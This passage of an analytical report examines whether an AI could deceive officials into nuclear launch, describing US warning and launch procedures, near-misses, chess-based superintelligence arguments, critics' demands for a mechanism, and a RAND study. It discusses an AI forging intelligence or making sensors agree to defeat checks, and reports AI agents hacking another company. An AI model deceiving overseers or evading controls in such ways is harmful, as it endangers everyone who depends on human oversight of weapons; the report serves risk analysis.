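# Could an AI trigger nuclear war by deceiving people, and must the mechanism be known to judge the risk?

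## How a nuclear launch is decided, and what the dispute is about

Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia keep part of their forces ready to fire within minutes of a warning. Because of that readiness, a few people who wrongly believe an attack is on its way could order one of their own. False alarms and misunderstandings have raised that danger several times since the Cold War began without leading to nuclear use, in events known as near-misses. As AI systems have become better at producing convincing text, speech and images, people have begun to ask whether an AI could create such a false belief on purpose.

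One side of the dispute argues that the near-misses show how easily a launch decision could go wrong, and that people can take the threat seriously without a detailed account of what the AI would do. The other side replies that nobody can assess a threat until someone states its mechanism, the causal steps that would lead to harm. A third view is that both sides are worrying about the wrong kind of AI, and that the real danger is an ordinary mistake by a system people trust. All three views depend on what would have to happen between a false belief and a launch, and the United States has published more about that than any other nuclear power.

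### From a detected launch to an order

The first warning of a ballistic missile attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of the missiles' engines during the first few minutes of flight. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the US would respond to a Russian attack, and puts detection at one minute after launch. The satellites send their data to ground stations, which pass it to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America), to Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, and to a command centre in the Pentagon.

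Staff at these places then have to work out what they are seeing. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that splits this work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as an aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten US interests from those that don't, and notification means telling the command centres. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", only traded off against how well the system performs. Newer orders may have replaced the instruction, but Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams must report by the fourth minute whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

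The main protection against a false alarm at this stage is a cross-check between two kinds of sensor. The official term is "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Sunlight that causes a false reading on a heat sensor should not appear on radar, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement between two satellites.

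The most important limit on the cross-check is time. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes five ground radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. They could detect an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes into its flight, and a president could decide to launch before their data arrive. Coverage can also be incomplete. Under the 2011 instruction, a sensor system gets the best rating, green, once it covers 75 percent of the area it is supposed to watch. Comparing sensors also gives less protection against errors in the computers that combine and display the data, where American false alarms arose in 1979 and 1980.

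If the warning looks serious, officers convene a conference. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the conference normally builds from the bottom up. Advisers first try to confirm the warning against other intelligence, more senior people join, and the president comes in last, if at all. In an apparent all-out surprise attack, the officers would probably bring in the president immediately. In Blair's account, the president is notified between the fourth and ninth minutes, and the briefing then takes about one minute. The head of Strategic Command explains the threat, the options for a response and their consequences, and makes a recommendation. The prepared options are in a "black book" inside the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. The president may also choose none of them and wait.

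No one has ever completed this process, so the time the president would have to think can only be estimated. Blair's timeline leaves about seven minutes, from the tenth minute to the seventeenth. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes". The estimates presumably differ in how much time they set aside for confirming the attack and launching the missiles. They also assume that the incoming missiles take about thirty minutes to arrive from Russia. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time.

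A president who decides to fire tells the Pentagon which option to carry out, and staff there ask for the identifying codes the president carries on a card. The command centre then sends a short coded order to submarines, bombers and missile silos. Crews compare the order's codes with their own and unlock the weapons. On Blair's timeline, the first silo missiles leave at about minute 22, five minutes before Russian warheads begin to land. The codes establish that the order is genuine, but they do not show whether the belief behind it is true. Lewis notes that no one can cancel the order once it has gone out, even if they learn that the alarm was false.

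### Launch on warning and sole authority

The hurry comes from the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. (Lewis and others call this "launch under attack".) Missiles in silos cannot move, so a president who wants to retaliate with them may have to fire them before the incoming warheads arrive. The National Security Archive (2019) ties the practice to American war plans, which called for destroying enemy command centres, air bases and missile bases as fast as possible once a warning came.

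Sources disagree about how much the United States depends on this option. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a continuing "launch on warning" posture. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) say that successive administrations have kept the option but have had a policy of not relying on it, since submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate later. These two descriptions are compatible. Chambers, Warden and colleagues also say that officials would move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, rather than going straight from warning to launch, and that a decision to fire is possible but not the default. They rate the chance of a massive American launch against no real threat as "extremely low", and add that staff correctly identified every past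 false missile warning before it came to a presidential decision. Critics of prompt launch reply that a president who had responded to one of those warnings within thirty minutes would have started a nuclear war. Outsiders can't fully settle this dispute because the guidance behind the war plans is secret.

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. Advisers may object, but the president needs no one's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but according to the Congressional Research Service paper, doubts about an order's legality would lead to consultation and changes more often than to refusal. Legally, then, a deceiver would need to mislead only the president, although in a missile warning many other people would normally have examined the evidence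 first.

They would not necessarily have done so in every case. Knight-Boyle borrows a distinction from the political scientist Peter Feaver between situations where the military wakes up the president and situations where the president wakes up the military. Everything described above is the first kind. In the second, a president orders a strike with no missile in the air because of a belief about an enemy's intentions. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and comparing radar with infrared does not help correct a false belief about what a rival government is planning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, most analysts now see miscalculation or escalation during a conventional war or a crisis as the greater risk. An account of AI deception that considers only fake missiles on a screen therefore leaves out what may be the easier way to cause a nuclear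 war.

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia also watches for missiles with satellites and radars, but its leaders may have much less time. The physicist Postol (2022) estimates that radar would give them seven or eight minutes' warning of an attack by American submarines, a third to a quarter of what leaders in Washington would have. He also judges that Russia's satellites do not cover launches everywhere in the world. If he is right, Russian officers would have only radar to detect some attacks, with no second kind of sensor to check it against. Russia also inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, mentions it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a reminder that questions about machines and nuclear command are not new.

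Far less is public about China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment that China has large warning radars and infrared satellites, and judges an automated retaliation system unlikely. It also reports Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, and says this could undermine the cross-check. That concern is reasonable, because staff can't check radar data against satellite data if software merges the two before anyone sees them. India and Pakistan have released no comparable step-by-step account of how a warning would reach their leaders, so there is much less evidence for claims about how an AI might trigger a launch there.

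### What the two sides disagree about

Suppose that during a crisis a president reads a false report that a rival has begun moving nuclear warheads to its launchers. An AI could be involved in at least three ways. It might have invented the report because the false belief served one of its own goals. A "goal" here is a result that the system's behaviour works towards, whether or not the system is conscious. A foreign intelligence service might have used an AI as a tool to forge the evidence, in which case the deceivers are people. Or an AI that summarises intelligence might have produced the claim by mistake, and analysts might have believed it.

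The president ends up with the same belief in each case, but different evidence bears on each. Tests of whether AI systems deceive people unprompted are little help in estimating how often they make honest mistakes, and a better-behaved AI would not stop a forger who uses other tools. Published discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often concern forgery, sabotage or error. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports experts' fears that an adversary could hack an AI adviser, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. In these cases, a person uses an AI to deceive people. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses error. A system may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat, and staff may rely on the system too much. Neither possibility requires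 an AI with its own aims, so neither is direct evidence for the claim that started the dispute.

People also have different outcomes in mind, from limited nuclear use to human extinction. Nuclear use can be a single explosion. In one scenario from the workshops that Geist and Lohn describe, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and succeeded without a wider exchange. A large nuclear war would involve hundreds or thousands of warheads, and would require either further decisions to escalate or an enormous first strike. For humanity to go extinct, the effects of the war would also have to kill everyone, including people far from any target. Some authors deny only this last step. Someone can consistently hold that an AI might cause a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people and that humanity would survive it, so an argument against extinction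 does not refute a claim about nuclear use.

The dispute is about two questions. The first, a question of fact, is whether it is plausible that an AI could cause nuclear use by deceiving people, where "plausible" means likely enough on the evidence to deserve assessment or precaution. The second, a question of standards, is whether someone must specify the mechanism before anyone can call the risk plausible.

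Whether the danger is plausible and whether the mechanism must be known are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other. A person may think the danger plausible and the mechanism unnecessary, because near-misses show that the system is fragile whatever the source of the false belief. Another may require a mechanism and still think the danger plausible, having seen one that holds up. A sceptic may require a mechanism and find that every one proposed fails at some step. (A sceptic who has seen no mechanism can only say that nobody has shown the danger to be plausible, which is weaker than saying it is implausible.) Someone else may dismiss the danger without asking for a mechanism, because people have caught every false alarm so far and would probably catch this one. If general history can support alarm without a mechanism, it can in principle support reassurance too.

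Experts have taken the first of these positions about AI and nuclear war in general. Geist and Lohn write that participants in the 2017 workshops appeared to agree that advanced AI could increase the risk of nuclear war, but not on how or why. This could mean that many separate routes lead to the same danger, or that the agreement was shallow and would have broken down if participants had examined any one route closely.

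Much also depends on how much detail a "mechanism" must include. This report uses its own scale of three levels. The lowest is the bare possibility that an AI might deceive someone into launching. The middle level is a list of the stages that must all succeed, for instance that a false belief forms, survives checking, reaches someone with authority and moves that person to act. The highest is a full plan that specifies the particular systems, people, messages and timing. Published accounts of the American system are enough to list the stages, but a full plan would require details of command and control that governments keep secret. A critic who asks for a mechanism therefore needs to say whether a list of stages would be enough or a full plan is required.

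## The case that past near-misses are enough to take the threat seriously

People who take the threat seriously without a detailed account of the mechanism usually start from the near-misses. No single author seems to make the whole argument that an AI could deceive people into nuclear war, so the version below combines claims from different authors, in what is probably their strongest form.

1. False alarms and misunderstandings that nobody intended have already brought nuclear powers close to war.
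2. An AI that was good at deceiving people could cause such errors on purpose. It could choose the moment, and it could try again after a failure.
3. People can reasonably expect a much more capable opponent to get its way, even when they cannot say how.

If all three premises are true, the threat is plausible, and people can say so before anyone has described a pathway in detail.

### From accidents to deliberate deception

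*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes the most direct argument for the first premise. It cites Vasili Arkhipov, who talked a Soviet submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. It says "luck rather than wisdom" has saved humanity from nuclear war. Writing in Project Syndicate, the disarmament campaigner Parke (2023) similarly reads the history as a series of disasters that people averted by trusting their own judgement over a machine's. How close each event came to nuclear war is disputed, but the premise requires only that some unintended errors got far enough for a few people's judgement to matter.

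These authors mostly use the history to warn about machine error, though, rather than deception. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if an AI had been in control in 1983, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) cites the same incident to warn that an AI in an early-warning system might report an attack that isn't happening, and adds that AI could also reduce the risk by giving leaders more time. A World Economic Forum article (2018) about Geist and Lohn's study mentions an old fear that computers might bring on nuclear war "by mistake or malice", but the 1983 incident is evidence only about mistakes, so the argument needs its second premise to extend it to malice.

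A deliberate false alarm could be more convincing than an accidental one. Accidental alarms come at arbitrary times and often look odd. According to Chatham House, Petrov was sceptical partly because the warning showed only five missiles, which seemed too few for a real American attack. A capable deceiver could choose a more believable number and wait for a crisis in which leaders already expected an attack. Checking radar against infrared sensors guards against chance faults, but a deceiver with access to both would try to make them agree.

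A deceiver could also try more than once. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented figure of 1 percent per attempt, a hundred attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because after one exposed forgery, staff would look harder at the next suspicious report, and investigators might trace the forgery to the AI and shut the AI down. The advantage of repetition therefore depends on failures going unnoticed.

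Few authors defend the second premise in this form, but several come near it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help attackers hide the source of a cyberattack, so that the victim retaliates against an uninvolved country. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* describes a "degraded information environment", in which leaders launch weapons they would not have launched if they had fully understood events. Parke points out that when nobody can follow how a system reaches its outputs, it is hard to tell whether someone has compromised it. These cases show that false beliefs about an enemy could have many sources, but they do not show that an AI would create such beliefs to pursue a goal of its own.

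The premise also leaves out a difference between accidents and deception. A fault in a warning computer is already inside the system it misleads, whereas a deceiver has to get in or reach the decision-makers some other way. So the near-misses show that false information can travel far once it is inside the system, but they are much weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could put it there. The third premise is meant to fill this gap, because a sufficiently capable AI would presumably find a way in that people had not thought of.

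### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

The third premise comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in every kind of ability. Their main concern is human extinction, and nuclear war is only one possible part of that. The summary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) says that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players.

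Yudkowsky made the comparison much earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose an amateur watches Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. The amateur can only guess the next move by choosing the best one he can find himself, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change his predictions of single moves, but it does lead him to predict that Kasparov will probably win. A loss or a draw would count against that prediction, so the belief is more than disguised ignorance.

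*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the 2025 book's website, applies the same reasoning to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Anyone who could reliably predict Stockfish's moves could play at least as well as Stockfish by making those moves. Stockfish being stronger than an ordinary player therefore means, in part, that the player can't reliably predict its moves. The rules of chess determine how every sequence of moves ends, but no person can work through them all, and the stronger player knows more about where they lead. When Stockfish makes a move that looks strange, the move is most likely better than it looks.

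Unpredictable moves alone are not a reason to expect defeat. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* illustrates this with an opponent who picks at random among chess moves that look reasonable. That opponent's next move might be as hard to guess as that of the chess engine Stockfish, yet nobody would expect to lose to it every time. Our expectations differ because we know how each player chooses its moves. So not knowing what a superintelligence would do doesn't show that it would succeed. To conclude that, we need independent reasons to think that the AI is capable and is working towards a particular result.

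In chess, those reasons come largely from past games, which Elo ratings summarise. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists Stockfish's rating as 3,700 and the highest human rating ever as 2,882. With that 818-point gap, the human's expected score is about one point in every 110 games, and according to the post, that point would probably come from two draws rather than a win.

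Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. He says this requires knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He also takes for granted that his friend has a working car. To trigger a nuclear war by deception, an AI would likewise need a goal that a launch would serve, the skill to deceive, knowledge of how launch decisions work, and some way to reach the people who make them.

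### How far chess resembles the nuclear case

The most obvious difference is that chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports an objection that complex environments limit how well anyone can predict events, and therefore what intelligence can achieve. A deceiver would have to anticipate a president's mood, an adviser's doubts and a phone call from a rival leader. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that an agent doesn't need to foresee everything if it can watch what happens and adjust. MIRI makes a similar point in *The Problem* (2025) about Stockfish, which switches to another plan when an opponent blocks the first. But adjusting takes feedback, and while Stockfish sees every reply on the board, much of what happens inside a nuclear command is secret. A deceiver on the outside might not learn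 why a forgery had failed, or whether anyone had read it.

An AI in the real world also isn't limited to a fixed set of moves, as a chess program is. It could attack communications, recruit people or forge documents. These extra options favour the stronger side only if they are useful to it. People also have options that a chess player lacks, such as picking up a telephone, waiting for the next radar reading or disconnecting a computer.

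Starting material also matters. Chess players begin with equal forces, and a large enough handicap can cancel an advantage in skill. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess programs, has estimated that a pawn is worth roughly 200 Elo points. On that figure, the best human in history would be evenly matched with Stockfish if it started about four pawns down, and would be a heavy favourite if it started without its queen, which is conventionally valued at about nine pawns. This is a crude calculation, because it applies an estimate for one pawn to a whole queen, and a program designed to play with a handicap might do much better. A small handicap isn't enough. According to the LessWrong post, the chess program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in November 2020 after starting two pawns down.

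Nobody knows how large a disadvantage an AI would start with against a nuclear state. People control the weapons, the launch codes and the buildings, and they can cut the power to computers. Those who fear superintelligence reply that an AI could use its first gains to get more, so the disadvantage would not last. That is possible, but it adds a stage before the deception begins when people could notice.

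The nuclear case also lacks a record like Stockfish's. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that people can expect Kasparov to beat ordinary masters because his results show that he can. No AI is known to have deceived a nuclear command into a launch, and nobody can run a thousand realistic trials to see how often one would succeed. MIRI relies instead on how quickly AI has overtaken people elsewhere. It says that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. This is fair evidence that human ability is not a limit. But Go programs improved by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, each with a clear result, and an AI has no comparable way to practise deceiving presidents.

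The LessWrong post about Stockfish shows one more difference, although its purpose is to support the fear of AI. It describes a chess position called a fortress, in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, so the game is a draw. People can see this at once, while Stockfish still rates White as clearly winning. The post concludes that an AI could make elementary errors in some situations and still beat humanity overall, which seems right as a reply to people who dismiss AI because of its silly mistakes. But the position also shows that a weaker side can sometimes hold out against any amount of skill, because no winning plan exists.

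People whom an AI is trying to trick into a nuclear launch only need to avoid firing, which is like holding a draw in chess. They don't have to defeat the AI, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues say that firing is not the default. Extra skill won't help the AI if launch procedures leave it as little to work with as a chess fortress does, but it might help a great deal if they leave as much room as an ordinary chess position. The chess comparison can't show which is true, because that depends on the procedures themselves.

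### The goal, the access and the advantage in skill

The comparison takes several things about the AI for granted, and its goal is the easiest to overlook. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a reply to MIRI, objects that a chess program isn't really trying to win, because it doesn't look for more games to win or react when an opponent makes an illegal move. MIRI uses "goal-oriented" only to mean working persistently towards a result, which Stockfish does. The objection still has some force, because Stockfish controls only the pieces on a board, and its success there is no evidence that an AI would develop goals that a nuclear war would serve.

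A deeper problem with the chess comparison is that it depends on the AI's goal. Someone can be sure that Stockfish will win without knowing whether it will sacrifice its queen along the way. If an AI were working towards nuclear war for its own sake, with enough skill and access, the comparison would give a reason to expect nuclear war. If it were working towards something else, nuclear war would be one of many possible moves, and, as in chess, people couldn't predict whether the AI would make it. An AI that ran on human-built data centres and power stations would even have a reason to avoid a large war. MIRI argues that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for humanity. Even if that is true, it is a much better reason to fear disaster in general than to fear nuclear war in particular.

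*On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a critical essay on LessWrong, criticises the usual arguments about superintelligence for failing to separate capability from power. Even a brilliantly deceptive AI would have little power over a launch decision if it had no contact with the people involved, whereas one that summarised intelligence reports for a president's staff could influence the decision with much less skill. How close a system is to the decision may therefore matter more than how capable it is, and governments have more control over that access than over the general progress of AI.

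The advantage in skill would also have to be large, since a slightly better chess player often loses. Having many AIs might partly make up for a smaller advantage. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they outnumbered people and worked together. Having many AIs would help with a months-long campaign of forged reports, fake witnesses and personal messages, but it would probably help less in the few minutes after a missile warning, when only a handful of officers speak to the president.

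With these conditions, the third premise is reasonable but narrower than it first appears. It gives people a reason not to rely on having thought of every trick, but it does not show that a trick exists.

### Why a failed scenario does not settle the matter

Holders of this view think that asking for an exact plan is a poor test of the risk. Once someone describes a plan in enough detail to examine, defenders can usually find a way to block it. The plan also comes from a person, while the worry is about an AI that could think of better ones. If an amateur tried to explain how Stockfish would beat a grandmaster, the grandmaster might quickly refute the moves he suggested, but Stockfish would be just as likely to win.

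Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the extinction story in their book is not a prediction. Each choice they made may be plausible, but after a few choices the chance of that exact sequence is very low. Ten choices that are each 80 percent likely have about an 11 percent chance of all being right. They argue that the outcome can still be easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat their scenarios as illustrations, and say that some of the catastrophes they describe are incompatible with each other. They do describe mechanisms, such as a malfunctioning system that detects an imaginary attack and retaliates automatically, but they don't make the danger depend on any particular one.

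MIRI adds that it would be a fallacy to conclude that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because nobody knows the specifics. This is correct, but ignorance of the specifics doesn't justify pessimism either. MIRI's pessimism comes from its separate claim about the goals a superintelligence would probably have, and a reader who rejects that claim has no reason to share MIRI's pessimism.

The critical essay on LessWrong describes a recurring exchange in which someone offers a semi-plausible scenario, someone else explains why it wouldn't work, and the critic is told they have missed the point. To critics, the argument can seem impossible to win. That complaint is fair when people who take the threat seriously won't name anything that would change their minds. Here they can name evidence that would weaken their argument without anyone having to refute a scenario, such as evidence that no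 AI has a goal that a launch would serve, that none can reach the relevant people and information, or that extra skill adds little to a deceiver's chances.

How much a failed scenario shows also depends on why it failed. If a critic proves that an AI could not insert false missiles into a satellite feed because it could never get into the network, the AI might still forge an intelligence report that convinces a president that a rival is about to attack. But if a critic shows that presidents and their advisers would almost never order a nuclear strike on information they had not confirmed independently, that would count against both plans and most others, because every deception has to end with someone in authority believing it and acting on it. Having many possible ways to deceive people therefore adds little to the risk if the same safeguard would stop them all.

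## The case that a concrete mechanism must come first

Determining whether one safeguard would stop every deception requires saying what the deceptions have in common, which is already part of a mechanism. Critics go further and hold that nobody should call the danger plausible until the causal steps from an AI's lie to a launch have been stated. They argue that without those steps, a probability estimate has no basis and no evidence could count against the claim. They also argue that the same reasoning would make any capable agent a credible cause of any disaster, and that nobody can design a defence against a threat that hasn't been described.

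These arguments come mostly from the wider debate about whether AI could wipe out humanity, so they need some adapting to apply to a nuclear launch.

### The Munk Debate

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute put the objection to a large audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023. They argued against the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec research institute Mila argued for it.

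Karl von Wendt summarises the debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). He openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, so his account of their opponents needs some caution. According to him, Mitchell called the fears science fiction and "ungrounded speculations", and said they distracted from the harm AI was already doing. LeCun accepted that AI could become more capable than people and could go wrong, but he expected engineers to prevent this by improving AI step by step and not building unsafe systems.

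Only Mitchell's objection is a demand for evidence. LeCun made a prediction about engineers, which could be wrong even if nobody ever describes a mechanism. His prediction has not held up well so far. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. That is far from human extinction, but it is a failure to keep AI under control.

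Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution, and 92 percent said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The result was 64 percent in favour and 36 percent against, a small win for LeCun and Mitchell. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinion, but a net shift of three points could hide larger shifts in both directions. Von Wendt adds that outsiders didn't know how many people had answered the email, so the shift might be noise. The vote is poor evidence about which side had the better arguments.

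### Probabilities with nothing behind them

People can estimate the chance of an event by counting how often it has happened, by calculating from an account of how it comes about, or by trusting an expert's judgement. No deceiving AI has caused a nuclear launch, so there are no cases to count. Without a mechanism, nobody can calculate the chance either, so people have to rely on expert judgement.

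The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection about human extinction in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no established theory for calculating the probability that AI will cause extinction, so the published estimates are subjective judgements. They did not think governments should base policy on them.

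Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary enormously. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance within the next decade at more than 10 percent, the Los Angeles Times reports. According to von Wendt, Tegmark also put it above 10 percent in Toronto. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, while Mitchell declined to give a number. Tegmark's and LeCun's figures differ by a factor of at least ten million. When informed people disagree by that much, their estimates can't be measuring the risk very well.

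Numbers like these also lose their meaning as people repeat them. Von Wendt first listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio replied that the range was for only one stage, the arrival of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

A mechanism would help by splitting the estimate into parts. Suppose a deception has to pass four stages: the AI has a goal that a launch would serve (*G*), it reaches the relevant people or information (*R*), the false belief survives checking (*B*), and someone with authority acts on it (*L*). The chance that one such attempt leads to a launch is then

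P(*G*) × P(*R* | *G*) × P(*B* | *G*, *R*) × P(*L* | *G*, *R*, *B*),

where each term is the chance of passing a stage given that the AI has passed the earlier ones. If all anyone knew was that each term lay somewhere between 1 and 50 percent (invented limits), the product could be anything from 1 in 100 million to about 6 percent. So naming the stages does not produce a usable number by itself. But people can investigate each stage separately, with tests of AI behaviour for the first and records of past false alarms for the third, and whatever they learn narrows the total.

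The argument also counts against confident reassurance, because anyone who accepts that estimating a probability requires a known mechanism should call the probability unknown, not tiny. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they can track asteroids and count old craters. LeCun had no comparable evidence for AI, and neither did Mitchell when she treated the risk as negligible. A danger can be worth assessing without a precise probability, since people often begin an assessment because they don't have one.

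### Whether anything could refute the claim

The claim that an AI could somehow deceive people into nuclear war requires only that at least one workable route exists. Proponents could establish it with a single good example, but a critic could refute it only by ruling out every possible route, including ones nobody has thought of. Critics think the burden of proof should fall on the proponents because they have the easier task.

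Some of those people admit that it is hard. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as reckless AI development, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). The article also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi". The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns of such dangers, concedes in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it, which it calls "an inherently frustrating property" of the subject.

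A commenter on von Wendt's post makes a related point about the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The commenter accepts the thesis but thinks it shows very little, because it is equally true in worlds where dangerous goals are easy to avoid in practice. The thesis establishes that a hostile AI is possible, but calling one likely, or even plausible, requires a reason to expect that the AIs people actually build will have dangerous goals.

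People who take the nuclear threat seriously can answer that evidence that an AI lacks the goal, access or skill would count against their claim. But all three are parts of a mechanism, so anyone who offers them as tests has partly met the critics' demand. The objection therefore works against the claim that an AI could "somehow" trigger nuclear war, but much less well against an account that lists the stages.

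### Other capable deceivers

The argument from near-misses would also apply to almost any other capable deceiver, such as a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence services are good at deception, have existed throughout the nuclear age, and can send people to befriend officials in person. If near-misses and a capable deceiver are enough to make a threat credible, then these services have been a credible cause of nuclear war for decades. They would also be a credible cause of blackouts, market crashes and dam failures, all of which have happened by accident. An argument that applies equally to every capable agent and every disaster doesn't help us decide which threats to worry about.

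Broad and Metz write in *AI could possibly end humanity* that a gallon of anthrax, if "suitably distributed", could in principle end human life on earth, and that experts have long suspected North Korea and other hostile states of having the germ. None of these states has used it that way, and Broad and Metz point to deterrence as a protection against deliberate threats. The phrase "suitably distributed" also leaves out most of the difficulty. Someone who knew only that a hostile state had enough anthrax could easily have overestimated the danger, because they would not have known whether the state had a motive to use it or a way to spread it.

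One possible reply is that a very advanced AI would differ from a spy agency. It might be far better at deception, and deterrence might not work on it, since a system with nothing it wanted to protect would not fear retaliation. These differences could matter a great deal, but the reply then depends on claims about the AI's abilities, goals and situation, which go beyond capability and near-misses.

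The comparison with spies shows that capability alone doesn't distinguish a threat that deserves special attention from the many that states already live with. It doesn't show that the AI threat is absurd, because governments do treat hostile intelligence services as a nuclear danger and guard against them.

### Defending against something nobody has described

A government that feared false missile tracks would protect its sensors and the networks that carry their data, but this would do little against forged intelligence about a rival's plans. Checking its sources and keeping a direct line open to the rival would work better against that kind of deception. Mitchell's complaint about distraction also applies, because money and attention that go to an undescribed danger are not available for harms people can already see.

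Still, some measures help whatever the mechanism, so people can act before anyone has described the threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, which would lower the risk of extinction "whether from AI or some other cause". He also argues that AI safety research is worth funding even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because the same work reduces lesser and more certain harms. Giving leaders more time to decide would help against both forged data and sensor faults. But even these measures assume a little about the mechanism. Reducing the number of warheads, for example, helps because every route to nuclear war involves using them.

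The argument is stronger against precautions that require large sacrifices. Halting AI development would block any route that needs a more capable AI, and nobody would have to describe the route first. Vermeer rejects this because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a "highly uncertain" catastrophe. Even someone who disagrees with him about the size of the benefits can accept the principle behind his answer, that a government should want to know more about a danger before giving up something valuable than before adding another check to a warning system.

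### RAND's search for a scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from May 2025, is the fullest attempt to meet the demand for a concrete mechanism. Vermeer, who proposed the study, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. All three were sceptical, and they hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". One such scenario would have refuted their hypothesis.

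The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as success. They worked out what an AI would need to do with each of three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) to leave no survivors.

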